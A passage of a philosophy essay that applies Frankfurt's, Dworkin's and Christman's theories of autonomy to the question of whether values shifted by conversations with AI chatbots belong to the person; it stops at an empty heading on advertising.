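# Are values formed with AI a person's own? Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman on autonomy

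## What it means to ask whether an AI-shaped value is one's own

Autonomous people govern themselves by acting on desires and values that are their own. Since the 1970s, philosophers have developed rival theories of what makes a desire or value one's own, and three of the most influential come from Harry Frankfurt, Gerald Dworkin and John Christman. The standard examples are addicts, victims of hypnosis and people raised to be subservient. People now form and re-rank some of their values while talking to AI systems or reading what those systems select for them, and it is not obvious what the theories imply about such cases.

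In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) describe a woman who is offered a better-paid job in another city, but whose partner prefers the city where they live now. She asks a chatbot what to consider. It lists considerations on both sides and leaves the choice to her. Suppose she cared about both her career and her relationship before the conversation, but put the relationship first. Afterwards she puts her career first and takes the job.

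Nobody told her to take it, but Rahman and colleagues point out that an exchange can look balanced and still dwell on one side, for example with four paragraphs on career prospects and one on the relationship. Their experiment suggests that short conversations of this kind can change people's reported priorities, at least for a while. The woman already wanted to get on in her career, and what changed was how much that counted against something else she wanted. This counts as a value shift, which is a change in what a person values or in how much weight they give a value against others. Her career ambition is now an AI-shaped value because its content or weight is partly the result of interaction with an AI system.

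Knowing what caused her new ranking does not settle whether it is hers. Suppose a perfect record of the conversation showed that she would have kept the relationship first if the chatbot had covered both sides more evenly. We could still think either that the chatbot reminded her of an ambition she had been neglecting for years or that it biased her. To choose between these readings, we need an account of what makes a value a person's own.

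### What autonomy covers

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025), Christman describes autonomy in simple terms as governing oneself by considerations and desires that belong to one's authentic self and are not merely imposed from outside. He distinguishes this personal autonomy from moral autonomy, Kant's idea that a person imposes the moral law on herself. Personal autonomy can concern any part of a life, including which job to take.

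Autonomy also differs from freedom of action, which Frankfurt described as roughly "the freedom to do what one wants to do" (quoted in Sider, *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*). The woman with the job offer has that freedom, since both cities are open to her and nobody will stop her moving. Autonomy concerns the wanting itself. Christman, in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), separates the two with a case in which a hypnotist places a preference in someone's brain and she then acts on it. The idea of restraint doesn't fit this case, because the hypnotist is making her do something, not stopping her. The distinction matters for AI because two common safeguards, keeping every option open and leaving the decision to the user, protect freedom of action. The chatbot in the example followed both, but whether the woman's ranking is her own is still an open question.

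Philosophers usually divide the requirements of autonomy into two families. Competence conditions are the abilities that autonomy requires, such as reasoning, self-control and the capacity to reflect. Authenticity conditions determine whether a desire or value counts as the person's own. A victim of hypnosis may reason impeccably towards the goal the hypnotist gave her, so competence does not guarantee authenticity. A person can also lose competence without any change in her values. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of AI support. This loss of skill does not imply any change in what the clinicians care about.

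Policy documents often fail to distinguish these senses of autonomy. Prunkl (2022) found in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* that some guidelines use "autonomy" to mean protection from manipulation, while others use it to mean keeping human control over decisions. Giving a passenger authority over a driverless car doesn't protect her from a feed that exploits her weaknesses, and protecting her from the feed doesn't give her authority over the car. The question about the job offer is one of authenticity, but competence still matters because all three philosophers tie ownership of a value to reflection in some way, and people can lose the ability to reflect. If relying on chatbots made someone worse at reflecting, it would also make her a worse judge of which values are hers.

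We can call a person autonomous as a whole or autonomous with respect to a single desire or value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who run their lives well in general but cannot control their smoking. Dworkin treats autonomy as a property of whole persons, while Christman is willing to apply it locally, to single desires or values. The local question is the useful one for AI influence, because the doubt is only about one ranking, not about whether the woman runs her own life. But anyone who tests single values with Dworkin's theory is using it in a way he did not intend.

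Christman also distinguishes basic autonomy from ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. Ideal autonomy means being as authentic as possible and free of manipulative influence, and perhaps very few people, or none, achieve it. Much depends on basic autonomy, including legal responsibility, equal political standing and protection from paternalism (other people overriding one's choices for one's own good). Christman therefore argues that a plausible account has to count most adults as having basic autonomy. So even if the woman's new ranking turned out not to be really hers, she would keep her basic status, and her partner could not use that finding to justify making the decision for her.

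### Why "free of all influence" cannot be the standard

A value can be one's own even if other people influenced it; otherwise, nobody would have values of their own. The woman presumably learned to care about a career from parents, teachers and colleagues, and her partner's wish to stay put also influences her. John Stuart Mill, who strongly defended individuality, did not require a person's desires to be free of influence. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* quotes, he counts a person's desires as his own when they express his nature "as it has been developed and modified by his own culture".

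A standard that every adult fails would imply that no one has even basic autonomy. It would also be uninformative about AI, since it would rule out the influence of a chatbot, a frank friend and a good novel equally. And it leaves no room for influences that help. If the chatbot mentioned how lonely a first year in a new city can be, and she had not thought of that, she probably reflected better for having talked to it. Dworkin's formula for autonomy, which Christman quotes, allows for this by distinguishing influences that subvert people's reflective and critical faculties from influences that "promote and improve them". Whether an AI-shaped value is one's own then depends on how we draw that distinction.

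### How the theories differ

Substantive theories restrict what an autonomous person may value or how much she may depend on others. Some philosophers argue that a person who hands over her choices to someone else's authority is not autonomous, however freely she does it. Critics usually object that "autonomous" then becomes a label for lives the theorist approves of. Defenders reply that a purely neutral theory cannot explain why people prize autonomy, and that reasonable people could all accept a modest amount of built-in value.

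Procedural theories, including those of Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman, place no restriction on the content of a person's values. On these theories, whether a value is her own depends on how she holds it or how she came to hold it, so a devout nun's values and a hedonist's can both qualify. This is an advantage in assessing AI influence. Suppose two people rank career above relationship, one after a year of thought and the other after a slanted conversation with an AI. They hold the same value, so a restriction on content cannot distinguish them. The disadvantage is that a procedural theory has no objection to a servile value as such. If an AI system nudged people towards servility through a process the theory allows, a procedural theorist would have to accept the resulting values as their own.

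Among procedural theories the main split is over history. A structural theory judges autonomy by a person's present psychology alone. A historical theory judges it partly by how she came to have the value. Imagine two women who are identical in every psychological respect today, down to their second thoughts about the job. One arrived there over many years, and a hypnotist installed the lot in the other last night. On a structural theory they must get the same verdict, whereas a historical theory can separate them. (The labels vary between authors. Joel Anderson's *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts "structural" Frankfurt with "procedural" Dworkin and Christman, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "procedural" for any theory that is neutral about content. The wider use is the one adopted above.)

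On Frankfurt's structural theory, a desire is a person's own when she wants it to be the one that moves her to act, whatever caused it. He offered this as an account of free will, and others adopted it as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Dworkin adds a partly historical condition, procedural independence, which requires that other people have not subverted the person's reflection on her desires. On Christman's historical theory, a value is a person's own if she would not repudiate it after reflecting on how it arose. All three positions have changed over time. Buss and Westlund record in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* that Frankfurt modified his account many times and that Dworkin later stopped requiring people to identify with their motives.

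### Continuous, invisible and pervasive

The hypnotist acts once, on one victim, and anyone who learns what he did can identify the interference. AI influence often differs in three ways.

The influence can be continuous, working through many small steps. Karen Yeung's *Hypernudge* (2017) is an early description of this. A nudge is an arrangement of options that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding anything, such as putting the salad in front of the lasagne. That arrangement is fixed, whereas Yeung described nudges based on large-scale data analysis as "networked, continuously updated, dynamic and pervasive". A chatbot that someone consults every day can have a similar effect even if nobody planned it. The woman asks about the job, then about a flat, then about the first long-distance quarrel. She might accept each small change in her outlook and be dismayed by the sum of them.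 There is also no obvious moment of change to examine, and the International AI Safety Report notes that little research has followed users for long enough to measure cumulative effects.

The influence can also go unnoticed. A person can know she is talking to an AI without realizing that the four paragraphs on career prospects moved her. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, what participants thought of the chatbots did not predict whose priorities had shifted, so a user's impression of an assistant may be a poor guide to its effect on her. This is a problem for any theory that relies on reflection to settle whether a value is a person's own, because people cannot reflect on an influence they are unaware of until someone tells them about it.

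AI influence can also be pervasive, reaching most people and most of life, which makes it hard to detect. To find out whether a chatbot changed her priorities, the woman could compare herself with friends who do not use one, or look at parts of her own life where she never asked it for advice. Without these comparisons she has little evidence, and she may well ask the same chatbot whether it has been influencing her. Pervasiveness also raises a problem for the theories. If AI influence disqualifies a value, and the influence is nearly everywhere, then most adults have few values of their own, which is hard to reconcile with basic autonomy.

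Upbringing is also continuous, mostly unnoticed and universal, and people still regard much of what they got from it as their own. So these three features cannot by themselves show that a value is not a person's own, though they make it hard to find out whether it is. They also come in degrees; a single conversation about a job offer, for example, is barely continuous.

### What would make a verdict usable

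In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) set out conditions of adequacy for the concept before he analysed it. It makes sense to set criteria first when comparing theories, too. A theory's verdict on an AI-shaped value is usable if it is definite, if people can reach it from evidence they can obtain, if the theory distinguishes some influences from others, and if the verdict does not depend on who applies the theory. A theory could be right about what makes a value one's own without giving usable verdicts, because nobody could tell whether a particular value qualifies.

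A theory gives a definite verdict if, together with the facts, it implies either that the career-first ranking is the woman's own or that it is not. If the answer depends on how one interprets "endorse", the theory needs more work before anyone can apply it.

The demand for obtainable evidence is harder to meet. Records of the conversation would count, as would questionnaires from before and after it and the woman's reaction to seeing the record. What she would conclude after flawless reflection would not count, unless something observable can stand in for it. Prunkl argues that watching what users do is not enough to tell whether a system manipulates them, and that one has to test whether they endorse their decisions when they get a chance to reflect critically. That seems feasible for one user and one decision, but it is much less clear how to do it for years of daily use, particularly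 as outside researchers have limited access to real interaction data. The International AI Safety Report adds that there is no consensus definition of autonomy for human–AI interaction.

A usable theory has to distinguish influences that leave a value one's own from those that don't, so it can neither require values to be free of all influence nor approve every influence an AI system could have. It should at least be able to treat a chatbot that buried the case for staying differently from one that set out both sides fairly, or else give a reason why that difference is irrelevant.

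The last condition is needed because the people who apply a theory often have a stake in the result. The woman's partner would like to conclude that the chatbot talked her into it, while the chatbot's developer would like to conclude that she made up her own mind. If both can get the answer they want from the same theory and evidence, the theory has not helped. Not everyone would accept this condition. In *Disputing Autonomy*, Anderson argues that theories like Frankfurt's and those like Dworkin's and Christman's both struggle to make sense of how people make, dispute and settle claims about autonomy, because they treat autonomy as metaphysical when it is normative and practical. On a view like his, some disagreement between the partner and the developer may be a normal part of working out whether she was autonomous. That could well be right, but they would still need a way to settle the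 disagreement that did not depend on which of them had more influence over her.

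## Frankfurt: endorsing the desires one acts on

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures, rather than what autonomy is. His answer was the structure of their wills. Many animals have desires, and some seem to deliberate, but humans can also want their desires to be different. Frankfurt (2005) described this ability again in his Tanner Lectures, saying that people can observe their own mental life as if from a distance and approve or disapprove of what they notice.

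### Desires, wills and three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. The woman with the job offer has a first-order desire to take the job and another to stay in the city her partner prefers. In Frankfurt's usage, someone can want a thing without knowing it, while sincerely denying it, or while much preferring something else. A person's will is only the desire that moves her to act, or would move her if she acted. Frankfurt calls such a desire effective. If the woman fully intends to stay but signs the contract anyway, her will is the desire to take the job.

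A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't get any. By contrast, someone may already want to concentrate on his work and also want that desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves one to act. He regards second-order volitions, not second-order desires in general, as essential to being a person.

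Frankfurt illustrates the idea with drug addicts who share the same physical addiction and will all take the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. By forming that volition, he identifies with one desire and withdraws from the other. He can therefore sensibly say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is literally his. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict and may plan cleverly how to get his next dose, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

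The willing addict is the most useful of these figures for thinking about influence because, on Frankfurt's account, he acts freely but lacks free will, though the two usually go together. He lacks free will because he would act on the craving whatever he wanted, so he isn't free to have a different will. Yet he takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he also wants the craving to move him. In Frankfurt's phrase, he has "made this will his own". Scanlon points out that the addict acts on a desire he wants to act on only by coincidence.

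Frankfurt requires very little of a second-order volition. It need not be a moral judgement, and a person need not form it deliberately. He notes that some people are moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or struggle. In a footnote he allows that someone may form these volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, giving no serious thought to what is at stake. So if the woman wants her ambition to win because the last paragraph she read was about promotion, she has a second-order volition just as much as someone who thought about it for a year.

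### From free will to autonomy

Later philosophers who treat Frankfurt's account as a theory of autonomy mostly use its idea of making a desire one's own. Free will in his sense is closer to a competence condition, since it concerns whether a person could act on a different desire if she wanted to. A woman who couldn't help putting her career first would lack free will in this sense, but her ambition could still be authentic, just as the willing addict's craving is his own.

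Applying Frankfurt's work on free will to autonomy requires some care. His remarks about manipulation, and much of the debate they started, concern free action and moral responsibility. It might be fair to blame somebody for acting on a value that isn't authentically hers, or the reverse. His later work does bear on autonomy, however. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a chapter about his approach to autonomy, argues that critics often missed his aim, which was to shift the discussion towards how people avoid being passive about what they care about. It seems reasonable to use his account of ownership as a theory of authenticity, as long as one remembers that he usually defended it while discussing other subjects.

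### What makes the higher-order desire one's own?

Gary Watson raised the best-known objection in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order volition is itself only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have any special authority over other desires. Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires, having them without caring which of them won. If so, adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. Requiring a third-order desire to endorse the second-order one raises the same question about the third-order desire, and so on without end.

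This regress matters for AI influence. Suppose the conversation with the chatbot changed how strongly the woman wants a career, and also made her want to be someone who puts her career first. Her endorsement is then as much a product of the conversation as her ambition is. If we doubted the ambition because of where it came from, the endorsement won't remove that doubt.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In 1971 he wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work can say there is no further question about whether he wants to want this. Watson thought this was arbitrary if it just meant refusing to consider higher orders. And if commitment is what makes a desire someone's own, the hierarchy doesn't explain it, because people can commit themselves directly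 to a course of action. Adrian Piper objected that nobody can simply decide whether questions remain. An unresolved or suspect matter will raise them, and "no amount of mere 'decisiveness' will make them go away".

Watson himself thought that people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only then come to want the corresponding desire to win. This fits the woman better than Frankfurt's picture, because she asked the chatbot about the job and not about her desires. Watson also separates what people value from what they merely want. In an example close to her case, someone may feel reluctant to move away from her family only because of her upbringing, without judging that she has good reason to stay. So it would be a mistake to assume that the woman's old ranking was authentic and that only the new one needs defending.

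Frankfurt revised his answer in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). According to Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, he admitted there that his earlier notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". He compared identification to checking a sum, an analogy also discussed in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. It is arbitrary to stop checking because you are tired, but not because you are confident of the answer and expect any further check to confirm it. In the same way, a person can stop reflecting on her desires once she sees no unresolved conflict and expects that more reflection would not reveal one. The regress then ends with a decision she has a reason to make, rather than with another desire.

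A person who has made up her mind in this way is wholehearted, though she may still have opposing desires. The unwilling addict still craves the drug, but he is sure which desire he wants to act on. Frankfurt contrasts this with ambivalence, where a person sides with both of her conflicting desires. He says a person can resolve a conflict either by rejecting one desire altogether, as the unwilling addict does, or by keeping both and ranking them. The job offer calls for ranking. The woman can be wholehearted about putting her career first and still love her partner and be sorry to go.

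But a person can also be half-hearted about a decision. She can say she has made up her mind and later discover that she hasn't. If we need a further act to make the decision hers, the regress starts again. Her confidence can be misplaced too, for instance if she saw no conflict because the chatbot hardly mentioned the considerations that would have produced one.

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt stopped looking for an extra act or attitude to explain identification. He held that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means having no tendency or inclination to change her condition. She need not think her condition is the best possible, and she might accept a change if one came along. Because satisfaction is the absence of such a tendency, it can't add another desire to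 the conflict, and it gives her nothing new to endorse.

This stops the regress but lowers the standard. The endorsing desire no longer has any special authority; it is hers because nothing in her resists it. A person may also feel no urge to change because she is exhausted or depressed. Frankfurt responded that the absence of this urge has to result from her understanding and assessment of how things are with her, so mere numbness doesn't count. It is hard to say how much she must understand. If she had to know how her desires arose, Frankfurt's theory would be historical, and he never accepted such a theory.

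### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's best-known case, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is about two philosophers. Ann works on philosophy nearly all the time and enjoys it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things. Their dean wants more output from Beth, so he hires psychologists to find out which hierarchy of values makes Ann so productive. Neuroscientists he has also hired then install that hierarchy in Beth overnight and erase her competing values. Beth is now Ann's psychological twin in every respect that matters here. When either of them reflects critically on her life, she fully supports it.

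Most people want to say that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that Beth's isn't. Weimer (2009) points out in *Beyond History* that a structural theory can't draw this distinction, because their present psychology is the same. Ann wholeheartedly wants her love of philosophy to move her, so Frankfurt must count it as her own, and he must then count Beth's love of philosophy as her own too.

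Some structural theorists look for a hidden difference. Weimer discusses David Shoemaker's suggestion that people under mind control can't critically reflect on the attitudes implanted in them. But the dean's team can leave Beth's capacity for reflection intact and make the new values so central that she uses them to assess everything else. The more she reflects, the more secure those values then become. Vargas (2006) gives a smaller case with the same structure in *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency*. Octavio normally suppresses any urge to whistle at women. Just before a woman walks by, a neurosurgeon secretly gives him both an effective desire to whistle and the wish to act on it.

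Frankfurt accepted that the twins get the same verdict. He had already allowed in 1971 that another agent could be responsible for someone's having free will. In a footnote he imagines that somebody deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. The addict and the person who addicted him may then both be fully responsible for his taking the drug. Frankfurt compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, each flick a switch that turns on the same light. Each is fully but not solely responsible for the light. Similarly, a developer that built a chatbot to favour careers could be fully to blame for what it did to the woman without her ambition being any less hers.

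He made his argument more explicit in *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), where he held that if a person identifies with what moves her to act, the causes of her action and of her identification are irrelevant to whether she acts freely. In a 2002 reply to John Martin Fischer, he added that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway. He saw no reason for it to matter whether those circumstances are natural forces or other people's designs.

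In his 1971 essay, Frankfurt probably did not mean that free will depends on how a person's will comes to match their second-order volitions, since he accepts that people might have free will by chance. A few pages earlier, though, he says that a person can feel the lack of free will on realising that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance", and course notes from Pomona College raise the question of whether it matters how the match comes about. Frankfurt's remark fits the willing addict, whose craving would prevail even if he turned against it. The addict lacks control now, whatever his past was like.

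In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) argues that we all began as agents with a psychology we didn't control. If that ruled out acting freely, nobody could ever have begun to act freely. Cyr's main illustration is a short story by Greg Egan in which surgeons repair a man's brain with a network built from the records of 4,000 dead people. The man can then adjust his tastes with an imaginary slider. At first he doubts that he is really the one who loves the woman he has chosen. Later he decides that everyone makes a life out of an inheritance they didn't pick, and that he just had to face the details more starkly.

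The argument shows that an uncontrolled origin isn't enough to make a value alien, but not that origins never matter. Beth, unlike a child, already had values that she had refined over years, and the dean destroyed them. One could hold that this loss is the difference between her and the rest of us. Defenders of Frankfurt can reply that we react as we do because the dean wronged Beth terribly. Talbert (2009) argues similarly in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* that such cases involve clear wrongs to the victims, but that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are responsible.

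The reply is harder to accept in cases of harsher manipulation. In a case Cyr adapts from Mele, psychologists replace the values of an exceptionally kind woman with those of a sadist while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, because she remembers how she used to be, but on reflection she endorses it and acts on it. She still meets Frankfurt's conditions for acting freely, though few people would find it natural to say that she does act freely.

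McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, calls Frankfurt's kind of response a hard-line reply, because Frankfurt denies that the manipulation takes away freedom. Someone who gives a soft-line reply argues that manipulated people differ from the rest of us in some relevant way. McKenna favours the hard line where possible, partly because a critic can answer a soft-line reply by redesigning the example until the difference disappears. He also notes that most people can't shed most of their deeper values at will. For example, he can't just decide to stop caring about his wife's welfare. So Beth's inability to shed her new values does not by itself distinguish her from anyone else.

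McKenna quotes an objection by Robert Kane that uses B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, about a community whose founder conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. They are content and wholehearted, and nobody coerces them. On Frankfurt's account, they are as free as anyone could be, but Kane says that their wills are not their own because their controllers created their purposes. Their lifelong conditioning is closer to pervasive AI influence than Beth's overnight operation.

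Vargas describes this dispute as a stalemate. People's reactions to the examples vary with what they think about reasons and personal identity, so he doubts that manipulation stories alone can settle it. He reports that most philosophers who have considered the issue think that history matters, but he concludes that it matters sometimes, and less often than we might suppose. The implausible verdict on Beth is a real weakness in Frankfurt's theory but probably doesn't refute it, since historical theories need a way to distinguish acceptable histories from unacceptable ones, and ordinary upbringing makes that difficult.

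### A manipulator who never stops

Frankfurt thought one kind of manipulation destroys freedom. *Three Concepts of Free Action* discusses Don Locke's example of a devil or neurologist who controls a person, and distinguishes two forms this control could take. In one, the manipulator intervenes continuously, so that a specific intervention causes each of the subject's mental and physical states, as with a marionette's movements. Frankfurt says the subject is then not a person at all. His life is a series of episodes with no inner connection, and any pattern in it comes from the manipulator rather than from the subject's own nature.

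Alternatively, the manipulator might install a stable character and then rarely or never alter it. The subject's thoughts and actions then follow from this character as he responds to his surroundings. Frankfurt sees no reason to deny that such a person can act freely. The subject can identify with some of his desires just as other people do, and by doing so he takes responsibility for them. Beth's case is of this kind, assuming the dean leaves her alone after the first night.

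This need not be a concession to historical theories, because a theory can require a process that takes time without requiring anything about what happened before the process began. The marionette is disqualified because his states don't depend on one another, which is a fact about how his mind works at present, even if it takes a while to observe. Vargas makes a similar point about deliberation, which also takes time.

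AI influence is often continuous, but in a much weaker sense than the control of Frankfurt's marionette, even when someone consults a chatbot every day. Each answer the woman gets affects her through what she already remembers, believes and cares about. Unlike the marionette, she thinks for herself between conversations and may ignore the advice. Whether she is a marionette depends on what produces each of her mental states, not on how often she uses the system, so even very frequent contact would not make her one.

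Vargas mentions a subtler kind of control that worries historical theorists, in which someone determines which considerations occur to a person. A slanted assistant exerts some of this control. Opponents of the historical view answer that covert manipulation is objectionable, but the person remains responsible as long as her faculties remain intact. Frankfurt's distinction suggests the same conclusion, because someone who decides from a biased selection of reasons still decides from her own character.

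Some cases in between are unclear, because Frankfurt gives no threshold for changing a character too frequently. A value might fade within days if an AI system stopped reinforcing it, and perhaps such a value belongs more to the system's activity than to the person. But Frankfurt's claim about the marionette concerns whole persons. Extending it to single values would imply that many values sustained by friends, colleagues and congregations aren't a person's own either. Someone might also know that her ambition needs daily encouragement and be glad to get it, much as the willing addict would take steps to revive his craving. So the distinction rules out total control, which no current chatbot or feed comes near, but not ordinary AI influence.

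### The test for AI-shaped values

Frankfurt wrote about desires, while many AI-shaped values are rankings. The translation is fairly direct. To value a career above a relationship includes being disposed to act on the ambition when the two conflict, and Frankfurt's question is whether the person wants that desire to win. On his mature view, an AI-shaped value is a person's own if:

- she wants it to move her when it bears on what she does, or, for a ranking, wants the higher-ranked desire to prevail in a conflict; and
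- she is satisfied with wanting this, meaning that she has taken stock of her own state of mind and has no inclination to change it.

The test also presupposes that she is a person with a lasting character and not a marionette, which is true of everyone in the cases below. If she wants some other desire to prevail, the value is not her own even when she acts on it. If she is ambivalent, she has not yet made it her own, and further reflection might settle the matter either way. If she has no view about which desire should move her, she is like the wanton in this respect, and she merely has the value.

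Her testimony is the obvious evidence, and it is much easier to get than a full history of the influence. It is not conclusive, because Frankfurt allows that people can be unaware of their desires at any level, or deceive themselves about them. If she says she is happy to put her career first but keeps looking for excuses to postpone the move, that is evidence that she isn't satisfied. Records of the conversation may also help. Vargas notes that a structural theorist can use a person's history as evidence of her present psychology, as long as the history doesn't itself decide the question.

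Suppose the woman takes the job and is glad that her ambition prevailed. By Frankfurt's test the new ranking is her own, however slanted the conversation was. A month later she reads the record, notices the slant, and wishes she were less ambitious. The ranking is then no longer her own. But by the same test it was hers when she signed the contract, because at that time she wanted to be moved by it.

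## Dworkin: reflection that others have not subverted

Gerald Dworkin starts from Frankfurt's idea of identification but adds a condition for cases like the woman's, where the same influence may have produced both a desire and the person's approval of it. He set out this theory in *Autonomy and Behavior Control* (1976), during debates about using psychosurgery, psychotropic drugs and conditioning to change behaviour. He thought these techniques might affect autonomy in different ways and to different degrees. To tell them apart, he had to ask how people come to endorse their desires as well as whether they do.

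### Authenticity plus procedural independence

In Dworkin's formula, autonomy is authenticity plus procedural independence. By "authenticity" he means that a person identifies with her desires, goals and values after reflecting on them, much as in Frankfurt. Procedural independence requires that nothing has influenced this process of identification so as to make it "in some way alien to the individual", a phrase quoted by Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*. (Dworkin's "authenticity" is narrower than the authenticity conditions described earlier. Both halves of his formula are authenticity conditions in that broader sense, since both help determine whether a value is a person's own.)

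The formula doesn't require people to be the source of their own desires. Dworkin accepted that nobody chooses their motivations from scratch, but thought an autonomous person "can still judge them after the fact". If an advertising jingle leaves someone craving chocolate, the craving may be her own, provided she can reflect on it properly. Dworkin cared much more about the history of a person's reflection than the history of her desires.

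Unlike Frankfurt, Dworkin can therefore say that Beth's love of philosophy isn't her own, because the dean's team also installed the standards by which she endorses it. Christman describes a hypnotist who implants a desire along with an instruction to keep identifying with it even after learning about the hypnosis. The hypnotist produced the victim's identification with the desire, however decisive it is. Irving Thalberg objected that procedural independence brings back the regress, since each act of identification would need to be backed by another. But Dworkin's condition restricts how others may influence an identification, and doesn't require the person to endorse that identification.

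Dworkin's examples of influences that subvert reflection are hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence. He says much less about what supports reflection. Vice infers from his account that people need an education that develops critical skills, a tolerant society, open debate and some sympathy from others. She complains that Dworkin never explores these conditions adequately.

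### From identifying to being able to reflect

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin no longer required autonomous people to identify with their desires. He described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. On this view, an autonomous person can ask whether she wants to act for her present reasons, even if her answer would be no.

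One of Dworkin's reasons was that brainwashing, he argued, interferes with the victim's ability to make or reject identifications, rather than with any particular identification. He also worried about people who waver. Someone might approve of her ambition on Monday and resent it by Thursday, but Dworkin thought we could assess autonomy only over long stretches of a life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was also responding to objections about what "identify" means. If it means acknowledging a desire as part of oneself, an addict can identify with a craving he hates. If it means approving of the desire, nobody can be autonomous with respect to a trait they regret having.

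The change creates problems. A person who acts on a desire she detests can now count as autonomous as long as she is able to reflect on it, and she may not even need to use that ability. Vice's example is Isabel Archer in Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, who is intelligent and reflective but comes under the control of someone who wishes her ill. Vice argues that Isabel is autonomous under Dworkin's new definition, which is hard to reconcile with the future the novel suggests for her. The new definition also omits procedural independence, although Dworkin still discusses that condition elsewhere in the book. Taken alone, the definition would imply that Beth is autonomous, because the dean left her ability to reflect intact.

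The 1988 version has a further problem with AI-shaped values, because the capacity to reflect belongs to the whole person. The woman with the job offer could reflect on her desires before she talked to the chatbot, and she still can. That is a reason to call her autonomous, but it doesn't show whether her new ranking is her own. The older formula is therefore better for judging single values. The 1988 version is still useful as a competence condition, since an AI system could in principle damage someone's ability to reflect.

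### Choosing to obey

Dworkin distinguishes procedural independence from substantive independence, which would require an autonomous person not to defer to others in her decisions. He rejects this requirement, writing that an autonomous person can be "a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner". On his view, someone who decides to live as her priest directs may be fully autonomous.

Dworkin's main argument is that requiring substantive independence would make autonomy incompatible with loyalty, commitment and love, because people who love someone often let that person's wishes determine what they do. He also thought that people with different ideals should be able to share a fundamental moral concept, and that they would be unlikely to agree on one that favoured self-reliant lives. Vice connects this to Isaiah Berlin's warning about those who claim to know what is best for another person's "true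 self".

Dworkin can still object to some obedient lives. Vice describes a contented wife who devotes herself to her husband's comfort because nobody made her aware that she could live differently. She fails the test of procedural independence. Another woman might consider several ways of living, choose the same one, and pass. The same reasoning applies to someone who decides to do whatever a chatbot recommends. Dworkin would not object to the deference itself, but he would want to know how she came to trust the chatbot, for example by checking its advice over a year or simply because it flattered her.

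Vice thinks Dworkin's account is too permissive. Her main example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who identifies with his role and reflects on it at length. She argues that he meets both of Dworkin's conditions but doesn't govern himself, partly because of what he values. Dworkin could reply that a life in service subverted Stevens's reflection, but then much ordinary socialisation would also count as subversion. It would be more consistent for him to say that Stevens is autonomous and that his life went badly in other ways. Dworkin did expect people who reflect critically to be suspicious of authority and custom, but as a prediction, not as part of his definition.

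### Where subversion begins

The main objection to procedural independence is that Dworkin never properly drew the line between subverting reflection and improving it, though he acknowledged that one has to draw it "in a non ad hoc fashion". A list of examples doesn't do that. The woman's chatbot didn't hypnotise her, and it isn't obvious that it manipulated her. We could add its slant to the list or leave it off, but our choice would probably depend on whether we already thought the ranking was hers. Also, not everything on the list is always subversive. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, describes a smoker called Samantha who has tried everything and asks a hypnotist to help her quit. It would be strange to say that the hypnotist undermines her autonomy by helping her quit.

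Dworkin might reply that the objection sets too high a standard of precision. He deliberately offered a characterisation of autonomy instead of necessary and sufficient conditions, because he thought such conditions would strip the concept of the complexity that makes it useful. Many good concepts have clear cases at either end and unclear ones in between. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it helps less with AI influence, most of which falls in between.

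Vice suggests a more principled reading, on which procedural independence limits how others may influence people but does not require their values to have any particular origin. Compulsion permanently rules out autonomy only if it destroys a person's ability to assess and change her values. This gives a reason for distinguishing brainwashing from good teaching, and explains how people can eventually make values their own that others forced on them. But it would treat nearly all AI influence as compatible with autonomy, because a conversation can mislead someone's judgement on one occasion without weakening her general ability to reflect.

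We therefore need a way to tell whether someone interfered with her reflection in a particular case. An obvious proposal is that an influence subverts reflection if it works by bypassing reason. Philosophers debated a similar idea in the 1980s when they argued about advertising.

### Advertising as an earlier test

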